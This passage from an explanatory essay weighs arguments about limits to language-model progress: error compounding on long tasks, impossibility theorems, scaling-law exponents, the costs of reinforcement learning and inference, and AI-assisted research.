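Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. He also noticed that people did better than the model predicts. The humans in METR's study succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, from which the model predicts a 0.4% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

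Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, the next simplest in the statistics of survival:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

S is the probability of completing a task of length t, λ sets the overall timescale, and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The failure rate stays constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, against about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had improved almost entirely through λ, with little change in k.

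The choice of curve barely matters at 50% and matters enormously at 99%. For an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks, the two curves imply:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |
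| 99.9% | 42 seconds | half a second |

METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The constant rate predicts a ratio of about three and the Weibull curve a ratio of nearly seven, so the data fall between them. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long, which is why Ord calls horizons at such high success rates "deeply uncertain".

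The falling failure rate may also be an artefact of mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Overall success is 50% after one hour and 41% after two, where a constant rate would give 25%. The failure rate seems to fall because most hard tasks fail in the first hour, even though the rate is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can never rule this out, and that even a failure rate that rises during a task could produce them.

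Running the same task several times helps reveal differences in difficulty between tasks, because those differences make the runs succeed or fail together. When Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs, the older of two data releases suggested a rising failure rate for all five of the strongest models. But this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested an equivalent assumption on arithmetic and found that it did not hold.

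The test problems start from a digit and apply a series of multiplications and additions, each using the result of the one before. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version. Zhao ran 100 problems eight times each on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task doubled to 96 steps.

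So e can rise with the length of the task rather than staying fixed for a given model, which makes long tasks harder than LeCun's formula implies. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a fresh task, starting from the correct midpoint, its error rate dropped back to the level of a short task. This suggests a remedy, but it requires a midpoint known to be right. Both models are far weaker than the best ones, and frontier models may lose less accuracy on long tasks.

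### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) applied that remedy as fully as possible. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that doesn't write out long reasoning.

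Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy and the current position but no history, so old mistakes could not mislead the model. The program queried the model for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to contain errors.

If each call is right with probability p and an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the chance that a wrong answer wins is roughly ((1 − p)/p)^k. An error rate of 0.2% per call would normally produce a mistake within the first few hundred moves. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about 8 in a billion per move, so the chance of any mistake in a million moves is under 1%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

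The result disproves the claim that an autoregressive model cannot be part of a reliable long process, but it doesn't show that a model can do any long task. The researchers supplied the strategy and cut the task into identical pieces, whereas in most long projects, deciding what the pieces are is a large part of the work. Voting also works only if the model's mistakes vary from one call to the next, because a mistake that the model makes every time would win the vote.

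### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that limits exist. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) begins with Cantor's diagonal argument. It numbers all possible language models and all possible inputs, then defines the "correct" answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to input 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one answer wrong, and if a wrong answer counts as a hallucination, every model hallucinates.

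The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on any property of language. Mohsin and colleagues point out that it holds for any architecture and training method, so it applies to every computer program, including LeCun's world models. The "truth" in the proof is a function constructed to contradict the models, so the result doesn't show how often they will be wrong on questions that people ask. A second theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model, but its printed proof has a small error. It picks the model to contradict by taking k modulo k + 1, which is always k, so it contradicts each model only once. Using a list in which every model recurs infinitely often fixes the proof.

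The next theorem uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A language model that must answer yes or no will therefore be wrong infinitely often, though people face the same limit and can still debug software. The model could avoid these errors by sometimes answering that it doesn't know, but the theorem doesn't allow that answer.

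The final theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of strangers. No pattern connects them, so a model has to memorise each one, and the number of training examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. Only this one of the four theorems matters in practice, because models do get rare facts wrong. But it applies to models answering from memory, and a model with a search engine can look up a birthday.

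Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, asks a more useful question, which is how reliable a model could be on a particular task. The answer is a ceiling,

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of it the prompt removes. No model can beat the ceiling, because no amount of processing can add information that the prompt leaves out. For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, R* is 1, so there is no barrier at all. For factual questions and vague requests it is below 1, but retrieval, tools or a clarifying question can raise it. Only tasks without a settled right answer, such as creative writing, have a permanent gap.

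The ceiling, R*, is a share of information, not a success rate. If a user asks for a sorted list without specifying the order, and is equally likely to want it ascending or descending, R* for that choice is zero, yet a guess is right half the time. Asking the user one question raises R* to 1. Majumdar also argues that writing token by token lowers reliability further, especially where distant parts of a text depend on each other, and that an ideal checker stepping in at intervals can minimise this loss, a formal conclusion that agrees with the experiments.

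In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), physicists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi go much further, concluding from scaling laws that raising models' reliability to the standards of science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". The exponents fitted to DeepMind's data do show that reducible loss falls slowly with compute, but this limits only what a developer can gain by training larger models. Meyerson and colleagues instead made a handful of extra calls to a small model, which cut the error rate per move from around one in 500 to one in a hundred million.

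Measured ceilings have a poor record too. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two families of open models, OPT and Pythia, with up to 30 billion parameters. Their accuracy on the mathematics questions in MMLU stayed at 19–20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing, while their loss fell by 31%. Marín ran the tests in January 2024 on models that were already old, and describes the results as limits of specific implementations. The results show that loss can improve substantially without any gain on a given test, but they don't rule out a later gain.

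### What written reasoning adds

Theorems about the transformer show that it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however many it performs in parallel. For example, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer can track a ball hidden under one of five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles if it has to answer immediately.

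A transformer's limits depend on how much it can write before answering. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how much different amounts of writing add. If the number of intermediate tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they help slightly. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track a ball through a series of shuffles by writing down its position after each one. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a tractable problem.

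Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing product, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, could in principle compute anything that any computer can, given unlimited time and a loop that feeds its output back in. They reduced a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, to 2,027 simple rewriting rules, and found a single prompt with which the model applied every rule correctly.

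These replies refute the claim that next-token prediction is too weak a form of computation. They show only that suitable weights or prompts exist, and training may not find them. They also assume that every step is correct, so compounding errors remain a practical problem. The reasoning also requires computation, and a later argument about diminishing returns depends on this.

### Recombination and the mathematics of 2026

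A less formal objection is that language models only recombine what people have already written. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called such models "stochastic parrots". Proving an open problem in mathematics is a good test of this objection, because the proof cannot be in the training data.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, reports that hundreds of further solutions followed in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they would be if placed by chance. According to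 Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

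The length of that proof is evidence about compounding errors. To write 17.4 million lines without checking and have a 90% chance that all of them are right, a model could average no more than one error per 165 million lines or so. The model doesn't need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again.

Several results also contradicted what experts had written. OpenAI's model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected 2. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, for three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026) observes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*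 that the counterexample is very quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Every proof is a recombination in the sense that it applies known rules to known statements. This is also true of proofs by people, so the objection sets no limit if it means only that. Mathematical results from 2026 refute the version that would set a limit, namely that models cannot reach true and important results missing from their training data.

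Marcus (2026) calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it has broad implications. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and that he and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of special-purpose brute force that led to little else. The comparison is strained because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers letters.

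His point about checking is stronger. Aaronson observed in November that mathematicians had not had to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had turned out to be wrong. Even in the field where AI has done best, it produced convincing but wrong proofs, and a checker made its results more reliable. De Toffoli and Duede separately object that a proof no one can understand adds nothing to human understanding. That objection concerns the purpose of mathematics and has little bearing on what models can do.

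ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of learning something entirely new than mathematics, which rewards wide reading. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the benchmark in March, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

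Within eight months, higher scores showed that the March scores did not mark a limit of the design. The gap of nearly 30 points between Astra's two scores shows how much the results depend on the software around the model. The scores also don't show whether models became better at learning new rules in general or benefited from practice on similar games.

### Uneven reliability

Questions that nearly anyone can answer give sceptics better evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question.

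The drop between the two figures shows that the models often answered a question correctly once and then got it, or a close variant, wrong. If they had failed only on a fixed set of questions, the figures would match. This looks more like Ord's constant chance of failure than an inability caused by the design, so repeated attempts or a checker should help.

Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. A model that misreads a picture reasons from the wrong facts, and generating more text won't correct them. Of the 2026 results, this comes closest to supporting LeCun's current claims about the physical world, though the test used only questions and involved no action. The models also look worse on this test than they would on a random sample of easy questions, because each item began with a known failure.

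### What counts as a language model

A sceptic can reply that these systems are no longer language models in the original sense, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning and give them calculators, search engines and proof checkers. "Only predicts the next token" stopped being an accurate description of the training goal once reinforcement learning became a large part of training. It still describes how GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude produce their output, since both are autoregressive.

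LeCun's formula was about a model's output. He said that only a major redesign could solve the problem, but adding a checker or a new training stage leaves in place the next-token prediction he objected to. The 2026 results therefore count as evidence against the claim that the formula describes a barrier, even though tools contributed much to those results.

Marcus has a better claim to have been partly right. He has argued for years that neural networks need to work together with symbolic systems, and Lean is one. But developers combined the two by connecting a language model to existing software and training the model on the results, without having to replace it or search for long for a new paradigm.

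The relevant system for a forecast is the one that produced the trend. METR measures agents that have tools, and the ECI scores models that have gone through reinforcement learning, so a proof that pretraining alone cannot achieve something has little bearing on where those curves will go. The remaining objection concerns work that no program can check quickly, such as running a business, treating a patient or handling unfamiliar objects. Reinforcement learning has less to reward in such work, and mistakes go unnoticed for longer. A trend measured mostly on automatically scored tasks is weak evidence about progress on that kind of work.

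## The case that each gain costs more than the last

A language model might face no fixed limit and still become too expensive to improve. Toby Ord makes the most detailed case for this view in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought. He accepts that scaling worked and that models improved quickly, but objects to how much compute this took. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He argues that in most fields, people who needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would conclude that their approach was going badly.

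### A million times the compute, or ninety

Ord's best-known figure comes from a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that total loss falls as compute to the power −0.050. Halving the loss therefore requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. Ord points out that if accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely meet powers above three in problems they regard as tractable.

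Hoffmann's 2022 formula gives a much smaller number. Its exponent on compute is 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. With the corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues, it takes about 49 times as much.

| Fit | What halves | Exponent on compute | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Total loss | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times |
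| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Loss above the floor | 0.154 | 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Loss above the floor | 0.178 | 49 times |

The figures differ so much because they measure different things. Kaplan's formula has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Hoffmann's formula has a floor of 1.69, and its figure applies only to the reducible loss above that. Ninety times Chinchilla's compute would halve its reducible loss of 0.25, but would lower its total loss by only 6%, from 1.94 to about 1.82. No amount of compute would halve the total loss, because 0.97 is below the floor.

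The two exponents are related by the reducible share of the loss. Multiplying the exponent on reducible loss by that share gives the slope of the total loss. When a third of the loss is reducible, the slope is about 0.154 × 1/3, which is Kaplan's 0.05. For Chinchilla, with 13% reducible, it is 0.02. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares exponents from about ten earlier works and finds the same pattern. Nearly every fit without a floor gives about 0.05, including one to Chinchilla's own data. OpenAI's published curve for GPT-4 gives 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also recovers roughly Kaplan's exponent from Chinchilla's formula by restricting it to the small models Kaplan used, counting parameters as Kaplan did and changing the fitting function.

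In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that a developer needs a million times more compute to halve "this error that's remaining". That figure is right for total loss, but halving only the part that a better model could remove takes closer to 90 times more compute. He also treats the bend in Chinchilla's curve as a sign that scaling is even worse than a power law, but a floor on the loss produces the same bend when the reducible part follows a power law exactly.

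Ord has a second argument that doesn't depend on which exponent is right. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. He says better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach each point on the curve without making the curve less steep. Experiments in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* support this claim. Five training algorithms had almost the same exponent at large scale, and the better ones saved a roughly constant share of the compute.

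But algorithmic savings matter more than Ord's comparison suggests, because developers repeat them every year. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it rises 90-fold in about 1.8 years, while actual compute rises only about 12-fold and better algorithms supply the rest. Each gain still requires the same increase in effective compute, but developers pay for much less of that increase.

### Returns that always diminished

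In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner made a simpler version of the argument in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI's new model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. Sumner argued that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks already knows a lot of economics, so reading 100 more would not make them ten times as knowledgeable. He doubted it would even double what they know. He expected language models to show similar diminishing returns from more text.

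Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that returns to scaling had diminished from the start, and that developers had used the power laws that describe this to design their models. He similarly argues in a post, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, that diminishing returns are news only if results are worse than the known laws predict.

Each doubling of compute requires twice as much added compute as the last and removes 10% of a smaller reducible loss, so each added unit of compute lowers the loss by about 55% less than before, even when the scaling law holds perfectly. A slowdown would mean that a model's loss was higher than the law predicts for its size, data and compute.

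Gwern also listed possible problems with a model like Orion. The training run might have been unstable. The model might have used only ten times GPT-4's compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. It might have predicted text as well as expected but done no better on tests, or done better on tests without users noticing. Most of these problems would disappoint customers without contradicting the scaling law. Sumner replied that he may have been right about the pace of progress for the wrong reason. By Gwern's test, OpenAI's loss record up to November 2026 shows the opposite of a slowdown.

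This reply answers people who treat diminishing returns as a new discovery, but not Ord, who knows that the scaling law has held and asks who will pay for the next step.

### What a small gain is worth

Whether each gain is worth its cost depends on how much customers value it, which no scaling law covers. If halving the reducible loss takes 90 times the compute, and nothing gets cheaper, revenue must also rise 90-fold to keep up with costs. If algorithms improve at the rate Ord cites, revenue must rise about 12-fold, and cheaper chips would lower that further.

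Ord concedes that real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures. He adds that if revenue rose more than proportionally with compute, one would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they could. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* presents him with a similar argument from OpenAI, that costs grow exponentially but so does the value of the product.

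There is good reason to think that a small fall in loss can matter a lot. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher on MMLU, and a lower error rate allows models to complete longer tasks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adds that a modest improvement may "unlock" a valuable or dangerous ability, for example by making a program reliable enough to use without supervision.

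The same CSET report compares computing budgets with how well AI models write computer programs. A model with a $10 million budget passed about 65% of tests, and one with a $100 million budget passed about 75%. Extending the curve gave 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. But people had already beaten those figures by finding better ways to use existing models. The curve was therefore a poor forecast of what programs AI would be able to write, although it was a reasonable estimate of the gains from adding compute to one method.

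In "AI scaling myths", a 2024 essay on the blog now called AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that scaling laws only cover the prediction of text, while users care about new abilities, which follow no known law. They thought developers might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. They wrote that companies were running short of good text and that customers wanted cheaper models more than larger ones. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

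Narayanan and Kapoor were right that loss doesn't determine ability, but that is as much a reason to expect surprising gains as disappointing ones. They also pointed to language models' poor scores on tests of unfamiliar tasks, but the ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 have made that evidence out of date. Developers did not rely on scaling alone, so nobody has tested the essay's main claim directly. Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on slow adoption. In the 2025 essay that gave the blog its present name, they argue that people and organisations will take decades to adopt AI fully, however quickly the models improve.

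### A test that stops at 100%

Some writers infer diminishing returns from test scores, which is much harder to justify. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) plots models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against their training compute. It fits an S-shaped curve anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, that rises steeply, passes 90% at about 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95%. On this curve, the tenfold increase in compute that brings the score to about 90% adds about 12 points, the next adds about three, and the one after that adds less than one. Shukla concludes that the mathematics proves there is a wall.

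The apparent plateau in benchmark scores comes from plotting the percentage of correct answers rather than the odds. No score can exceed 100%, so any model that keeps improving must eventually gain fewer points. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute triples a model's odds of answering correctly. A model that starts at 50% would then score 75%, 90%, 96% and 99% after successive increases. The gains shrink from 25 points to about two, although each increase still triples the odds.

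In Shukla's model, going from 90% to 95% accuracy takes 5.6 times the compute. He describes this as a lot for five points, but it also halves the number of wrong answers, and by that measure the returns are far better than any in the scaling laws for loss. If the conclusion depends on whether progress is measured in points or errors, the shrinking gains cannot establish a slowdown.

He also uses 0.34 as the exponent on compute, but in Hoffmann's formula 0.34 is the exponent on model size, and the exponent on compute is 0.15. Correcting this would change the shape of the curve but would not justify its ceiling. To detect a real slowdown, a researcher needs harder questions or a measure with no maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete.

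### Returns to reinforcement learning

The RL stage has no scaling law as well established as the one for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, model the share of problems a model solves as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 80% and B is 1, the success rate reaches 50% at C_mid. Ten times that compute brings it to about 75%, and a hundred times brings it to just over 79%.

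R is a percentage on a fixed kind of problem, so it must level off, as MMLU-Pro scores must. That makes the trend look worse than in pretraining, where the loss never quite stops falling. The fitted A describes one model, trained in one way on one set of problems. It doesn't limit what a better starting model could learn, or how well that model would do on harder problems.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most training runs end long before the plateau. It therefore compares the S-curve with a simpler formula in which success rises by a constant amount with each doubling of compute. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. In mathematics, their predictions were very reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Twice the compute is a small increase compared with the factors of ten by which developers have been increasing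 RL compute.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates returns over a longer range by measuring the slopes of charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On a hard mathematics contest for school students, letting the model o1 reason for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope for RL was half as steep, Ord concluded that RL would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. The trend continued with OpenAI's next model, o3, and across both models a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

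Those gains were cheap because developers started with so little RL. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much RL raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He thought xAI had spent as much on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4, and that other developers were close to doing the same.

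He then estimated that RL alone would need another millionfold increase, this time in total training cost, to match the jump between two GPT generations. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and running them on five years' worth of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps another jump or two from RL before the cheap gains ran out.

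The point about the low starting base is sound, because no developer can start from that low a base again. The millionfold figure is much less certain, because it combines a slope from one contest with rough conversions between pretraining, inference and RL, and depends on RL methods not improving. Ord's broader worry, that developers may be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, also depends on pretraining having stalled, which OpenAI's loss record no longer supports. Models improved a great deal in the year after his estimate. Those improvements may have come from sources other than RL, so they don't refute a limit on RL, but they do show that a limit on one input is weak evidence about progress as a whole.

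### Returns to longer reasoning

Developers can also use more compute on each answer. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also published by Forethought, Ord describes how they shifted towards this after efforts to train models much larger than GPT-4 ran into difficulty. Accuracy again tends to rise by a roughly constant amount each time compute grows by the same factor. Companies usually plot accuracy with compute on a logarithmic axis, which makes the exponential growth in compute look like a straight line.

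Ord tried to separate the two effects of RL training by comparing an ordinary version of Anthropic's Claude with a reasoning model probably built from it. The reasoning model did somewhat better with answers of the same length, and much better when it wrote about 30 times as much. Ord attributed 63% of the total gain on graduate-level science questions, and 92% of the total gain on a mathematics test, to longer reasoning. He warned that the 92% figure depends partly on drawing a straight trend line for a score that cannot exceed 100%.

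A training stage that adds 1% to the training bill can make each answer cost 30 times as much. Inference costs recur with every answer, so selling more answers doesn't lower the cost of each one.

Longer reasoning can only partly replace training. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) finds that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times more inference to make up the difference. Performance also levels off beyond some number of tokens, and models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, so the best results need both more training and more inference.

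### What an hour of an agent's work costs

If recent progress came mainly from spending more on each task, the trend in METR's time horizons would be misleading, because agents would be completing longer tasks at prices nobody would pay. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compares this with Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

He used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reached as its budget per task increased. Dividing the budget by the horizon gives the cost per hour of human work. At their most economical points, o3 cost about $40 an hour, and Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 40 cents. Hourly costs rose steeply as models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost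 $350 an hour and still failed half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that "unsustainably increasing inference compute" was driving part of METR's trend. He listed several weaknesses in this evidence, including the small number of models and METR's use of o1's high prices to estimate prices for OpenAI's models.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research disagrees. Its post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task should cost more, as it does for people. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $32. The cost has risen eightfold, but if an engineer earns $120 an hour, both models cost about 3% as much as the engineer. Progress of this kind can continue without AI becoming less competitive, and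 the warning sign would be a rise in AI's cost as a share of the human cost.

A later analysis on Redwood Research's blog used the tokens agents spent on METR's tasks to measure their cost as a share of the cost of human labour. Successful runs on tasks near a model's 50% time horizon cost roughly 3% as much as human labour, and this share did not rise from one leading model to the next. The time horizon doubled about every three months with no limit on cost, and at almost the same pace when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 as much as human labour.

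The two results differ mainly because Ord divided the maximum budget by the time horizon. An agent's successes on four-hour tasks help raise its 50% horizon, so the budget has to be large enough to pay for them, even if the horizon is only 1.6 hours. Most tasks use far less than the maximum. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models in the Redwood analysis, this kind of calculation overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

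The Redwood figures have a bias in the other direction, because agents may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. Including failed runs raised the cost share for some reasoning models, but the share still showed no upward trend. Neither calculation includes the cost of a person's time to check the work, which could easily exceed $1.29. But actual costs per run are better evidence than maximum budgets of whether METR's trend depended on unsustainable spending, and they suggest that it did not.

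Redwood allows for exceptions, and its earlier post suggests that the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably used much more compute relative to human cost. When a program can check the answer, an agent can keep trying for a long time, and using eight times as much inference might only double the time horizon. Each doubling would then make an hour's worth of work four times as expensive. A company might pay that much for a famous proof, but not for routine software.

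### If spending stops growing

If this view is right, progress would slow rather than stop when spending levels off. If training compute stays constant while algorithms continue to improve threefold a year, effective compute grows threefold a year instead of twelvefold. Under Hoffmann's exponent, reducible loss then falls by 16% a year instead of about 32%. The decline could be slower still if algorithmic progress also slows, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

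A constant budget also buys more compute as chips and software become more efficient. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives how much this helps. If efficiency doubles b times a year and developers spend the same resources every year, the reducible loss after t years, as a share of its starting value, is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(bt) − 1)/(b ln 2))^(−γ)

where γ is the exponent on compute. Lu's chart uses γ = 0.063, which is closer to the exponents people get when they fit total loss without a floor. Hoffmann's value gives a faster decline:

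| Efficiency gains | Fall in reducible loss over ten years, γ = 0.154 | Same, γ = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 14% |
| Doubling every two years | 50% | 25% |
| Doubling every 16 months | 59% | 31% |

If spending stays constant and efficiency doubles every two years, halving the reducible loss takes ten years, compared with a little over three when compute grows fourfold a year. The ten-year estimate is optimistic because Lu's formula adds up the compute from every year as if it all went into one model. A developer who trained a new model from scratch on the tenth year's budget would cut the reducible loss by 41%.

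The largest developers would also find it harder to stay ahead. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit The Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that diminishing returns will eventually leave these developers with little advantage, even if their compute keeps growing exponentially faster than everyone else's. Under the scaling law, a leader's advantage in loss can never exceed the follower's reducible loss, which shrinks towards zero as the follower's compute grows. Customers might still pay for the better model, because a very small difference in loss could decide whether an agent finishes a week-long task.

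## The case that AI-assisted research will speed progress up

Ord's cost comparison assumes that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year. Some forecasters think AI systems are now speeding up that progress. In their view, better models help researchers find savings faster by writing code, running experiments and finding faults in training runs, and those savings produce better models. If they are right, extrapolating from the years when people did nearly all the work would underestimate future progress.

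The size of the error depends on whether the help from each new generation of models outweighs the growing difficulty of research. Economists have shown that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily bring an intelligence explosion. When the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would, he assumed that the help would outweigh the difficulty.

### When progress feeds itself

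*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model of innovation, in which A is algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ is the amount by which A rises in a year. A doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. The elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is what matters here. It is the percentage by which Ȧ rises when A rises by 1% and the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed.

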